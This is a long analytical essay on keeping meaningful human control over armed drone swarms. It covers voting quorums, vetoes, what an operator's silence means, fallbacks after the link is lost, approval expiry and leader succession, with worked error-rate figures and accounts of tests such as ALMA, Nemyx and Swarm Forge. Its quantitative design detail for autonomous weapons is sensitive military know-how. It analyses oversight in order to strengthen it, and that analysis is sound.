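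| Naming a target or group of targets | Images or reports of the object, perhaps hours old | Whether this truck or convoy is a lawful target worth attacking | Finding it again, the timing, and the choice among the members of a group |
| Confirming each engagement | What the screen shows at that moment | Whether this attack should go ahead now | The search, the proposal and usually the choice of drone |
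| Holding a veto or one vote | The same as for confirmation | Whether to object, or how to vote | With a veto, whatever the person doesn't stop; with a vote, any case in which they outvote the person |
| Supervising with power to abort | The course of the attack, with some delay | Whether something has changed or gone wrong | Everything until the person steps in, and everything after a drone can no longer turn away |

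People who judge an attack early usually know more about its purpose but less about its surroundings than people who judge it later. The commander who sets the parameters knows what destroying a supply truck would achieve and has time to ask a lawyer. The operator who confirms the attack can see a bus behind the truck but may not know how much the truck matters. A proportionality judgment needs both kinds of knowledge, so a design that relies on the operator has to include a way to pass on the commander's estimate of the truck's value, for instance as an instruction that no truck on this road justifies an attack with civilians in view.

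Naming a group as a target needs care because the group can change after the operator has judged it. If an operator names a convoy of twelve vehicles from an image and a bus joins it ten minutes later, the swarm may treat the bus as part of the group, although nobody has approved an attack on it.

Most designs put human judgment at several points, but a person at any of them may have little influence. A person makes a real decision if they have relevant information, enough time to use it, and the power to change the outcome by saying no. If any of these is missing, their approval is only a formality, although the log will look the same as it would for a real decision.

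### Why one vote is not a veto

A manufacturer may describe a person as a "member of the team" whose judgment the swarm combines with the drones' findings. Whether that person has control depends on whether the drones can outvote them.

In the example of 1,000 objects, five drones that share one reading in a fifth of cases attack about 10.8 civilian objects under the three-of-five rule. Suppose the designer adds a person who is never wrong as a sixth voter and requires four yes votes out of six. False engagements fall only from 10.8 to 9.9, because the person's no vote changes the outcome only when exactly three drones are mistaken, which is rare. Nearly all the false engagements come from shared readings, where all five drones are mistaken and outvote the person five to one.

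With a veto, the same person would prevent all 10.8. Neither arrangement misses more real targets than before. A single vote is therefore nearly useless against common-cause errors, which are the main reason to include a person.

A person has a veto if the drones' votes together fall short of the quorum. With five drones and one person, requiring all six votes would achieve this, but it would also give every drone a veto, and the swarm would miss many more real targets. A designer can instead count the person's vote as three and set the quorum at six. The drones alone then reach only five, and the person needs at least three of them to agree.

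Pooling scores can hide the same problem. The log-odds of the scores from the five drones above the truck add up to 7.3. If a person who is 99% sure that the truck is civilian adds a score of 0.01, the total drops by 4.6 to 2.7. That is a pooled score of 0.94, so with a group threshold of 0.80 the swarm still attacks.

### What silence means

An operator with a veto may stay silent because they agree, are looking at another request or have left the room. The software can't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to decide whether silence means consent or refusal. A system described as letting the operator reject any attack could use either definition. If silence means refusal, the veto becomes a requirement to confirm each attack.

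Suppose a swarm finds a convoy and sends the operator twelve requests at once, all with the same thirty-second deadline. If the operator needs ten seconds to examine each request, they can examine only three before the deadline, leaving nine unexamined.

If silence counts as consent, the swarm carries out nine attacks that nobody has examined. In the example with shared readings, slightly more than half of the objects that pass the three-of-five rule are civilian, so about five of those nine attacks would hit civilian objects. If silence counts as refusal, the swarm carries out none of the nine attacks, which spares those civilian objects but also lets about four real targets escape for the time being.

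Treating silence as refusal doesn't guarantee that the operator examines each target. An operator who doesn't want to lose targets can press "approve" twelve times in thirty seconds, spending 2.5 seconds on each, and the log will show twelve human approvals. Properly examining all twelve would take four operators, or one operator with a two-minute window. The operator could also approve the convoy as a single target, but that moves the judgment earlier in the table and brings back the problem of the bus.

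Average workload can hide such a peak. If the swarm examines its 1,000 objects over ten minutes, it sends about twenty requests, which take the operator less than three and a half minutes in total. That workload seems manageable unless twelve requests arrive together, so a reviewer should ask for the largest number that can arrive within one window.

The window must also leave time for the operator's answer to reach the drones. Swarmer's operators can reportedly transmit to their drones only once a minute. If the drones waited thirty seconds and treated silence as consent, even a prompt refusal could arrive after the attack had begun.

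### Places and rules together

The value of each place for human judgment depends on the composition rule. The next table rates each combination of place and rule, assuming the person has adequate information and time.

| Place | Counting rule | Leader rule | Negotiated rule | Emergent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and rule | Decision, if someone has measured the error rates and shared mistakes | Decision, since the leader's error rates are the group's | Partial, since the designer can know the usual outcome but not the path to it | Signature for group attacks, which nobody can derive from the settings |
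| Mission parameters | Decision | Decision, if followers check the limits themselves | Decision, if the limits are not open to negotiation | Decision on each drone's limits; signature on group totals unless drones share a count |
| Named target | Decision, if members vote only on whether they have found it | Decision, though one misidentification by the leader redirects everyone | Decision, if members can't substitute another target | Signature, unless each drone checks for the named target |
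| Confirmation | Decision, with the quorum as a natural moment to ask | Decision, covering every follower's weapon | Decision, if the protocol has a step at which the group commits | Signature, unless a separate lock holds every drone |
| Veto | Decision | Decision, if it also stops the followers | Decision, if it applies before the group commits | Signature, since the swarm proposes nothing to veto |
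| One vote | Signature whenever the machines can reach the quorum alone | Signature, unless the person is the leader | Influence without control | Influence without control |
| Power to abort | Decision, if the order reaches every drone | Decision, if followers obey without waiting for the leader | Decision, if the order bypasses the negotiation | Decision only if each drone obeys directly, and the operator may notice the attack late |

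Many entries depend on a detail that a general description of the system would leave out. Under a leader rule, for example, a commander may set a box of airspace and assume that it applies to the whole group. If only the leader's software checks the box and the followers go where the leader goes, a navigation error in the leader takes all of them outside it. Similarly, if the leader relays orders and an enemy shoots it down just after the attack begins, the followers may never receive an abort order from the operator.

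The counting rule is the easiest to combine with human judgment, because the swarm reaches its quorum at a definite moment and can then wait for a person's decision. An emergent rule has no such moment, so a person exercises control mostly through the limits and locks on each drone.

### The ALMA test

A Swedish test in January 2026 is an unusually clear example of people exercising judgment only through mission parameters. The weapon was a low-cost loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target before it strikes. It came from BAE Systems Bofors under the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, and the Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the AI.

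In one drone mission, people set the parameters and one of them pressed a button to start it. They also provided a map, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone detected and located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. A pilot stood by to take over but did not have to.

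Tom's Hardware also reports that the mission was to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. People had therefore chosen a type of object and an area, and the software determined whether anything there was of that type and which object to attack. People had also decided earlier how to rank possible targets. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes onboard logic that selects targets using "mission requirements and real-time environmental data", so someone had to decide how much each requirement counts.

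The test organizers presumably knew which vehicles were on the range. If only one was an armoured engineering vehicle, setting the parameters came close to naming the target. On a battlefield, the same parameters would leave far more to the software, because nobody would have a complete list of what was there. The test shows that a drone can complete such a mission, but it provides little evidence about how much judgment people can exercise in war by setting mission parameters.

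The radio link explains the absence of human confirmation better than speed does. About two minutes remained after the search, and a ten-second look at the chosen vehicle would have lengthened the mission by about 3%. The drone needed no communication to complete its mission, which is an advantage under jamming, but a pilot can take over only while a link works. The pilot's presence on the range therefore does not show that anyone could stop the same drone while an enemy is jamming it.

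ALMA was a single drone, so it had no rule for combining the decisions of several drones. Five copies with the same map and ranking might all choose the same vehicle and attack it together. For a swarm, the people who set the parameters would also have to limit the number of engagements and know how the drones divide up the targets. The test was a demonstration, and no NATO procurement order has followed. NATO contributed a place in its start-up programme and 100,000 euros for a Scaleout project.

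### One person and four collectives

The best experimental evidence on sharing decisions with a swarm comes from a task without weapons. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020) asked 28 people, mostly aged 18 to 30, to supervise four simulated collectives of 200 drones each. Each collective had to find the best of several sites within 500 metres and move there. The best site was the nearest in easy decisions but the farthest in difficult ones, where support for poorer sites therefore built up before enough drones had returned to report the best one.

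The operators had three commands. "Investigate" made ten undecided drones favour a chosen site. "Abandon" made a collective ignore a site. "Decide" committed two drones to a site, and they then recruited the others, but it worked only if at least 30% of the collective already favoured that site. In effect, the operator had a block of ten votes, a veto over any single site, and a conditional power of approval.

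The experiment used three versions of the collective. One was an existing design inspired by honeybees, and another corrected for the disadvantage of distant sites. Both made their own choice if the operator did nothing. The third had no decision process of its own and waited for the operator.

| Version | Correct without operator (difficult decisions) | Correct with operator (difficult decisions) | Minutes per decision with operator |
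|---|---|---|---|
| Original, decides by itself | 52% (7%) | 79% (56%) | 3.0 |
| Corrected for distance, decides by itself | 75% (64%) | 88% (81%) | 4.0 |
| Waits for the operator | – | 93% (88%) | 5.3 |

Operators clearly helped, but with the original version, they and the collectives together still got 44% of the difficult decisions wrong, even though an operator could tell a collective to drop any site. With the version that waited, operators got 12% of the difficult decisions wrong. Operators reported more time pressure with the two versions that decided by themselves, probably because they had to act before the collective did, as Cody and colleagues suggest.

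For someone designing an armed swarm, this roughly compares a system that acts unless a person objects with one that acts only if a person approves. Being able to object was much less useful when the machines were fast, were often wrong and didn't wait. Waiting added a minute or two to each decision.

That reading calls for caution because everyone used the waiting version last, so practice may explain part of its success. Its lead over the corrected version was also not statistically significant. The corrected version, with its better algorithm, achieved most of what waiting did. It also needed only 2.2 interventions per operator against sites that already had support, compared with 4.8 for the original.

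Anyone who relies on a power to abort needs to anticipate which collective will act next, because otherwise they will often be watching the wrong one. During the trials, the experimenters asked operators to make forecasts, such as which collective would decide next. Operators answered correctly 90% of the time with the corrected version, 79% with the original, and 77% with the version that waited.

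These results come from a simulation in which a mistake meant choosing a slightly worse site. The operators' screens showed the drones' estimates of each site's quality, which were noisy but not misleading. The operators were correcting a known bias towards nearby sites, and nobody tested whether they would notice if the drones mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier. The accuracy figures don't carry over to weapons, but the findings about pace and defaults probably do, since they depend on time and attention.

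Two further studies used the same task to examine what operators see and how much they should intervene. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display that showed every drone with one that summarized each collective. Operators performed better with the summary and differed less from one another. It would suit a supervisor following a search, but an operator who must confirm an attack needs a picture of the truck, which a summary leaves out.

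*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews an earlier experiment in which light intervention worked best when operators had reliable information about the sites, and heavy intervention worked best when the information was wrong or incomplete. Operators can only apply this finding if they know whether their information is reliable, and a deceived swarm gives no warning that its information is bad.

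### Commanding a hundred vehicles

Larger tests have used real vehicles. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran field exercises for its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme at army training sites built to resemble towns. In the final exercise, one commander directed a mixed swarm of about 100 ground and air robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combines five components, such as the load on particular senses. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. The researchers conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of this size.

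Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* explains that commanders picked a "play", as an American football quarterback does, and could make small adjustments to it. They did not steer vehicles or approve each vehicle's actions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the system of another OFFSET team, which also fielded large swarms using mission-level objectives and meant a single operator to command more than 150 vehicles. Both teams therefore tested something close to setting mission parameters, and their results do not support the claim that one person could confirm a hundred separate attacks.

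Adams told the university that the periods of overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Such periods may be harmless in a search, since the vehicles carry on and the commander catches up, but they would matter much more for a person who approves attacks. If silence counts as consent, every request in six consecutive thirty-second windows could go ahead unexamined during three minutes of overload.

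The vehicles in these exercises were gathering information, and the commander was a trained member of the team that built the control system. A soldier with less training, under fire and responsible for lives, would probably do worse.

The number of drones one operator can safely handle depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They ran two online studies of what happens when a swarm's size changes, in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated flocks of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload.

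People tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease in the number of drones than when the flock had been at the smaller size all along. After a small increase, they tended to report an equal or lower workload than at a constant size. This effect on workload disappeared with large changes, but accuracy fell in every comparison when the flock grew by eight drones.

A swarm under fire loses drones, and an operator may also take over drones from a colleague. The experiments suggest that losses may not immediately reduce the operator's workload, and that a sudden handover is a bad time to ask for careful approvals. The evidence is modest, because watching coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from judging an attack. Hunt and colleagues themselves point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring.

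### Automation bias

An operator with enough time may still approve a wrong attack because the software recommends it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook what the automation has not pointed out, instead of checking other information.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They compared two groups doing a simulated flying task, one with a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right and one without. On a monitoring task, those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and accurate instruments in front of them.

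Experience with AI changes this tendency. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore leave operators with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much. However, the participants were members of the public whose mistakes hurt nobody, so military operators may behave differently.

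In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, and its trained operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. It also found technical causes, including a failure of the Tornado's identification signal, so automation bias was at most one part of the explanation. The operators were in the loop by any definition, but requiring their approval did not prevent the mistake.

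Better software can make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. With independent errors and a quorum of four out of five, the example swarm would send the operator about 300 correct requests for every wrong one. After 300 correct requests, few people would examine the next as carefully as the first.

The display also affects how independent the operator's judgment is. An operator who sees only a cropped image with the software's label depends on the drones' camera and model, so whatever misleads the drones can mislead the operator too. A designer can reduce this dependence by showing the wider scene first and the software's score only after the operator has formed a view, but this takes time that the operator may not have.

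Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of ethical questions about teams of people and drone swarms, that organizations can reduce a duty of oversight to a prompt on a dashboard. Operators then keep the formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. The review deals mainly with disaster response, but the problem is at least as serious for weapons, where an operator who had two and a half seconds to read a request might face a criminal investigation for approving it.

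### Whether each attack needs its own approval

Campaigners and some states have long disagreed about how late human judgment has to come. The British organization Article 36, which helped bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, called for such control over individual attacks. Many campaigners take this to mean a person must approve each engagement. Some states reply that well-bounded mission parameters can be enough, and negotiators still differ over treaty wording on human judgment.

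The argument for approving each engagement is that parameters can only reflect what people expected. The person who drew the box didn't know that a bus would stop behind the truck or that the soldiers in the trench would raise their hands. Someone who looks at the scene just before the attack might notice.

Defenders of mission parameters answer that commanders have never seen every target. An artillery officer may fire at a map reference based on reports, and the legal test is the care that went into the plan. Defenders can also cite the evidence on time pressure and automation bias. A two-second approval adds little protection, whereas a commander who spends an hour setting the boundaries of the mission area can exclude a whole village from it.

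The worked example helps show when each side is right. Under the three-of-five rule with shared readings, each civilian object the swarm examines has about a 1.1% chance of being attacked. In a box with 990 civilian objects, the expected number of false engagements is 10.8. An operator who catches eight out of ten mistaken requests reduces that to about two. If the commander can find a box with only two civilian objects, the expected number falls to 0.02 without any operator.

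A well-chosen box can therefore protect civilians better than a diligent operator, but only while the commander's knowledge of it is accurate. If a road reopens and forty civilian vehicles drive in, the expected number of false engagements rises to about 0.5, and nobody is there to notice the change, so the time limit matters as much as the boundary. Setting the mission parameters can reasonably be the last human judgment if the area holds almost nothing that people would refuse to attack, as with warships in an empty stretch of sea, and if the mission ends before that can change. On a road that civilians use, parameters alone are not enough, and requiring an operator's approval helps only if the operator has the time and information to refuse.

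Some people would reject this comparison because they believe a machine should not select a human being to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person would. They consider human approval of each attack a moral requirement. Their objection is strongest when the targets are people, as in the trench that Swarmer's drones attack, and weaker when the target is an empty vehicle or an incoming missile.

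## Deciding what happens when links, leaders or members are lost

An operator can refuse an attack only while the link to the drones works, and an enemy has a strong reason to break it. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes how skilled enemies in Ukraine have become at blocking the signals between drones and their pilots. Jammers and air defences also tend to be near what the enemy wants to protect, so a swarm is most likely to lose contact, and members, near its target. The swarm's rules for handling these losses may therefore govern more attacks than the mode its manufacturer demonstrates.

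In the example of 1,000 objects, an operator who catches eight in ten of the swarm's 10.8 mistaken requests lets about two through. If jamming cuts the link halfway through the search and the fallback allows the drones to attack on their votes alone, the swarm attacks about one civilian object before the link fails and more than five afterwards. A review of only the connected mode would cover a sixth of these mistaken attacks.

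Manufacturers' descriptions often don't specify what a swarm does when it loses its link to the operator. In December 2026, the Finnish company Patria and the AI developer NestAI unveiled SWARMR, a mixed swarm of scout and strike drones. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026), a human approves every engagement, and the swarm keeps coordinating if the ground link drops. Both claims can be true if the drones keep searching without the link but do not attack. If "coordinating" includes attacking, the drones would attack without human approval once jamming cut the link.

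### After the operator's link fails

A designer can choose among five basic responses, and each does something different to the judgment that people made while they were in contact.

| Fallback | What remains of the earlier human judgment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return | It lapses, and no attack follows | A jammer can defeat the swarm by sending it home |
| Wait | It is on hold until someone can renew it | The battery runs down, so the swarm needs a further fallback |
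| Self-deactivate | It lapses for good | The force loses the drone, which may leave explosives on the ground |
| Continue only against targets a person has named | The judgment of that target still governs the attack, but it ages | Nobody can respond to a change |
| Select new targets | Only the judgment behind the mission parameters | Nobody has judged the object that the swarm attacks |

Even civil operators treat an automatic return home as a hazard. Lamprecht, in *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft manual for a delivery-type drone system, warns that it may harm people or property because no pilot is in control. The danger is greater with an armed drone, which carries a live warhead back towards the soldiers who launched it.

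Waiting for contact to return keeps the choice open. When it returns, the operator should look at the scene again before any old approval takes effect. The operator also needs to know what the drones did in the meantime, which a drone that has destroyed itself can't report. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which the Swedish company Scaleout cut the connection to a ground computer running its recognition software. The computer kept working and, after reconnecting, sent its stored records, with critical alerts before routine telemetry.

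Designers can also combine fallbacks. A civil project described by FFG, Austria's research funding agency, scores the state of a drone's link, positioning and systems. As the score falls, the response moves from switching links to replanning the mission to returning home. An armed swarm could similarly search without attacking for two minutes, then return. If it lacked the battery to get back, it could disarm and land.

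The most important boundary in the table is between the last two rows. The US directive sets the same boundary for semi-autonomous weapons. If they lose communications, they may not select targets that no authorized operator had chosen. But continuing an attack on a named target is only as sound as the original approval, which may be several minutes old.

### How long an approval lasts

Suppose civilian vehicles pass near the truck at random, on average once every ten minutes. If the road was clear when the operator approved the attack, the probability that at least one vehicle has passed after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is 5% after thirty seconds, 39% after five minutes and 86% after twenty. Some of those vehicles would be gone by impact, but after twenty minutes the operator's observation that the road was clear is almost useless.

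Other parts of the judgment go out of date at different rates. A truck may still be correctly identified after its crew has surrendered or medics have started using it, and a building stays where it is while the people inside change. The military advantage of attacking the truck can disappear if the convoy it was supplying has withdrawn. How the operator specified the target also matters, because a drone given a position may hit whatever has since parked there, while one given the truck's appearance may follow a similar truck.

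A designer can attach an expiry time to each approval. The drone needs only a clock to obey it, so the limit still works under jamming. The approval in this example should expire after about one minute if the commander will accept at most a 10% chance that a civilian vehicle has come by. On an empty stretch of sea, it could last much longer.

With a short time limit, an enemy can cancel an attack by jamming for a minute. Missing targets this way is a real military disadvantage, but a long limit may result in harm to people nobody saw. A commander might sensibly allow twenty minutes for an isolated radar and thirty seconds for a truck on a public road.

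### The Nemyx live-fire test

Auterion's Nemyx is the clearest public example of software that continues an attack on named targets. In January 2026, one operator used it to attack three targets with three armed drones at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. Auterion (2026) states that the operator assigned objectives and authorized lethal effects, while the software handled navigation, formation, the final approach and keeping the drones out of one another's way. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) quotes a defence official who also describes a single operator commanding three armed drones. The official did not specify whether or how the drones used AI when asked.

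DefenseScoop dates the test to 8 January. Drawing on the department's video, it describes a "leader" drone that guided three others towards inflatable tanks, but Auterion's announcement, dated 13 January, mentions only the three strike drones.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told Hambling (2026), in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, that if all communication is lost, "each drone will use its best efforts to hit its ...". The operator had clicked on each of the three targets, so a person had judged them, at least through a camera.

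Losing the link after the operator has designated the targets has limited effect, because the operator has little left to do. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025) describes a US Army exercise in Hawaii where an operator designated four light vehicles, and the drones flew to them and completed a simulated attack without further input. Without the link, however, the operator loses the power to abort. Meier told Hambling that the system lets operators arm and disarm the entire swarm at will, but a disarm order has to reach the drones.

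Meier considers the links between drones hard to jam because the drones are much closer to one another than to the jammer. If he is right, the drones are more likely to lose only their link to the operator than to lose all communication. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, applies Meier's statement to the loss of the operator link alone, although he was describing the loss of all communication. The two failures belong in separate rows of the reviewer's table. If the drones can still exchange messages, one can take over a lost drone's target, but it has to find that target from a different position. If all links fail, no drone can learn that another has been lost.

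"Best efforts" also leaves unclear what the drone would do if the truck has driven out of view. It might give up, search for the truck or attack a similar one, and only the first two would respect the operator's choice. Auterion calls the test environment "contested", but neither the company nor the department reports that anyone cut the link during the attack. The question matters beyond the Florida test because Janes reports that thousands of drones planned for Ukraine will be able to run Nemyx.

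### Swarm Forge

The Florida test previewed Swarm Forge, one of seven "pace-setting" AI projects in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs Swarm Forge as a series of trials called Crucibles and wants to give military units working swarms within 90 days.

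In its call for proposals, *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), the CDAO asks for at least four drones that can complete missions from start to finish while communications are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. One such mission is "Find, Fix, Finish", which ends in an attack. The drones should work "in a non-deterministic manner" but stay under "meaningful human command". When orders can't reach the swarm, a commander can control it only through decisions made beforehand, and non-deterministic behaviour makes the results of those decisions harder to predict.

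DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the office also wants to be able to adjust confidence thresholds and classification types during missions. If an operator raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 because civilians have arrived, a drone out of contact will still use 0.80. If the software makes such adjustments itself, a jammed swarm could lower its threshold without anybody knowing. A reviewer should ask who may change these settings, and whether the swarm freezes them when the link fails.

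The office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for the trial of 22–26 June 2026, according to Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. Human commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official suspected that the software had reverted to earlier training on white Toyota pickups in a desert.

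If the link had been cut, nobody could have rejected the pickups as targets. Four of the five fallbacks would still have spared them, because no person had named them as targets. Under the fifth, in which the swarm selects new targets, the drones could have attacked them unless a separate lock on each drone enforced the boundary. Engineers can already build this fallback, since the Swedish ALMA drone can pick and strike a target without communication. The June mistake is a strong argument against using it near civilians.

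### A quorum that shrinks

Losing members can weaken a counting rule even if its wording stays the same. Suppose the rule requires "a majority of members in contact", and each drone still has a 0.05 chance of a false yes and a 0.9 chance of recognizing a real target, independently of the others. The table shows the group's rates of false yeses and recognized targets as members drop out.

| Members in contact | Majority of members in contact | False yes | Real target recognized | False yes with a fixed quorum of three | Real target recognized with a fixed quorum of three |
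|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 votes | 0.00116 | 0.991 | 0.00116 | 0.991 |
| 4 | 3 votes | 0.00048 | 0.948 | 0.00048 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 2 votes | 0.00725 | 0.972 | 0.000125 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 2 votes | 0.0025 | 0.810 | Cannot act | Cannot act |
| 1 | 1 vote | 0.05 | 0.900 | Cannot act | Cannot act |

A false yes is six times as likely with three members left as with five. A lone survivor forms a majority by itself, and its false-yes rate is 43 times that of the full group. But losing just one drone lowers the rate, because the four remaining members still need three votes. A manufacturer that tested only that case might wrongly conclude that losses make the swarm safer.

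The rule that all members in contact must agree deteriorates even faster. If members err independently, each loss multiplies the false-yes rate by 20, so the rate with one survivor is 160,000 times the rate with five members.

When drones' errors have a common cause, reliability falls less steeply as members are lost, but only because the full group was less reliable to begin with. If all the drones share the same reading in a fifth of cases, the majority rule's false-yes rate rises from about 1.1% with five members to 1.6% with three and 5% with one.

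A fixed quorum of three prevents the rule from loosening as drones are lost. However, if only three survive, they must agree unanimously and will miss 27% of real targets, and two survivors can't attack at all. Those limits are reasonable for a swarm hunting trucks on a civilian road, but harder to accept for one defending a ship against incoming missiles, where failing to act may kill the crew. In that case, a commander can authorize a smaller quorum before launch for a specified area and type of target, so that a person has at least decided to accept the higher error rate.

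Stricter thresholds only partly compensate for the loss of drones. Even if they cut each drone's false-yes rate to 1%, a lone drone would attack civilian objects almost nine times as often as the original five.

Even a fixed quorum depends on what the software counts as a vote. If two surviving drones vote yes and the software keeps a yes from a drone that crashed a minute ago, the count reaches three. That vote may have been correct, but it describes the scene as it was a minute ago or earlier, so votes need expiry times, just as approvals do. The software should also count each drone only once, even if it has viewed the truck from two angles.

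The table is based on the assumption that the drones still in contact are as good as the ones that dropped out. But the drones closest to the target may have had the best view and been the easiest to jam. If one of them had reported the bus behind the truck, a rule that counts only drones in contact would discard the swarm's most useful finding.

### Two decisions from one swarm

Jamming or a hill can split a swarm without destroying any of it. Suppose the five drones separate into a group of three and a group of two, and both can see the truck. Under "a majority of members in contact", either group may attack with two votes. The probability that at least one of them wrongly attacks a given civilian object is

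1 − (1 − 0.00725) × (1 − 0.0025) ≈ 0.0097

which is more than eight times the rate for the united swarm.

If every link between members fails, each drone's own vote is a majority, so the three-of-five rule becomes the any-one rule. The expected number of false engagements among the 990 civilian objects then rises from about 1.1 to 224, if the swarm has enough weapons.

A fixed quorum prevents rival decisions only if it exceeds half of the original membership. In a swarm of five drones, two separate groups could each meet a quorum of two, but at most one could meet a quorum of three. If the swarm splits into groups of two, two and one, no group meets a quorum of three, so none can make a decision.

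Splitting also undermines limits that apply to the swarm as a whole. If the mission parameters allow three engagements and each group keeps its own count, the two groups could carry out six. An operator who sees a bus and wants to stop the attack may be able to contact only one group. When the groups rejoin, the software has to reconcile their records. It should add their engagements together and apply any refusal that either group received to the whole swarm.

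Research on limited communication focuses on whether a swarm can agree at all. In *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, Kelly (2025) simulated robots that examined a floor of black and white squares and had to reach a common decision about it. The floor was 65% white in the easier version and 53% white in the harder one. Some regions blocked communication, either as one continuous zone or as scattered patches. Kelly compared several decision methods and found that coordination that took communication conditions into account helped the swarm reach consensus faster.

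Kelly also counted how many runs ended in a correct decision, a wrong decision or no consensus. A reviewer should ask for the same three counts under jamming, because an average time to agreement can look excellent if the manufacturer leaves out the runs in which the swarm never agreed. The simulation involved no weapons and no enemy who moved the blocked regions, so it supports the general remedy of moving to regain contact more strongly than it supports any particular figure. Drones that move may also lose sight of the truck they were judging.

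### Replacing a lost leader

If a swarm under a leader rule loses its leader, it needs a successor before it can make another decision. The planner can set the order of succession before launch, or the software can choose the drone with the best position, sensor or battery. Kelly describes designs in which robots organize themselves under a "brain" robot, which they can choose during operation. This lets a swarm adapt to losses, but people may not know at launch which drone will decide. In Kelly's experiments, more centralized control did not guarantee better performance, so restoring a single leader isn't always worthwhile.

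A drone that takes over as leader follows the same rule but may lack the previous leader's abilities. In the earlier example, wrongful attacks rise from about ten to about 50 if an ordinary drone leads the whole search instead of the one with the best sensor. An enemy can cause this change deliberately by shooting down the leader. The reviewer should therefore judge the rule by the worst drone that could lead, and check that each possible successor has the current area, time limit, target list and number of engagements already used.

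Approvals for attacks that haven't yet been carried out are harder to pass on. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck seen through the leader's camera, and the leader is shot down ten seconds later. The successor's camera shows the road from the other side, where two similar trucks are parked. The successor has the approval but may not be able to identify which truck the operator meant. Unless it can match the target reliably, it should request approval again.

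The effect of losing a leader also depends on when it happens. InternetUA describes a demonstration on a Maryland farm in which an Auterion operator selected five points on a tank in the lead drone's camera image, then pressed one button. Each of five drones locked on to its own point and flew the last 200 metres by itself. Losing the leader before the selection would have taken away the operator's picture, but after the lock it might have made no difference to the other four drones, because each already had its own aim point.

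A swarm can also end up with two leaders if it splits, or if an old leader regains contact after being replaced. Designers can prevent conflicting orders by requiring more than half of the original members to agree on a successor, and by numbering each appointment so that followers ignore orders from an earlier leader. Abort orders must be exempt from this rule, because they should stop the drones whoever relays them.

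Whether a person must confirm a new leader depends on what that drone will decide. If it only sets the group's course, the drones can safely choose it without asking anyone. If it authorizes force, a person should approve it, because changing the leader changes the group's error rates. But no approval can arrive if the operator's link ran through the old leader. Before launch, the commander can therefore approve a short list of successors that people have tested in the role, and limit any other drone that takes over to searching and returning home.

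## Why the place of human judgment must be settled before deployment

Approving a leader's possible successors before launch is one case of a broader claim that Burak Oktenli makes in his Lieber Institute article. He argues that the design of a swarm fixes where the human decision sits, and that a commander cannot later find a decision that the design never required. The full argument has four steps:

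1. A person decides about an attack only if the swarm waits for that person's answer, or can receive one in time to act on it.
2. Engineers and commanders build in the points at which the swarm waits or listens, and they do so before it flies.
3. During an engagement, nobody has the time to add another such point, and often nobody has a link to the drones.
4. If the design had no such point, nobody decided about that attack, and no investigation can find a decision that nobody made.

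Oktenli states the steps about design and about the missing decision. He leaves the other two implicit, but the conclusion depends on them.

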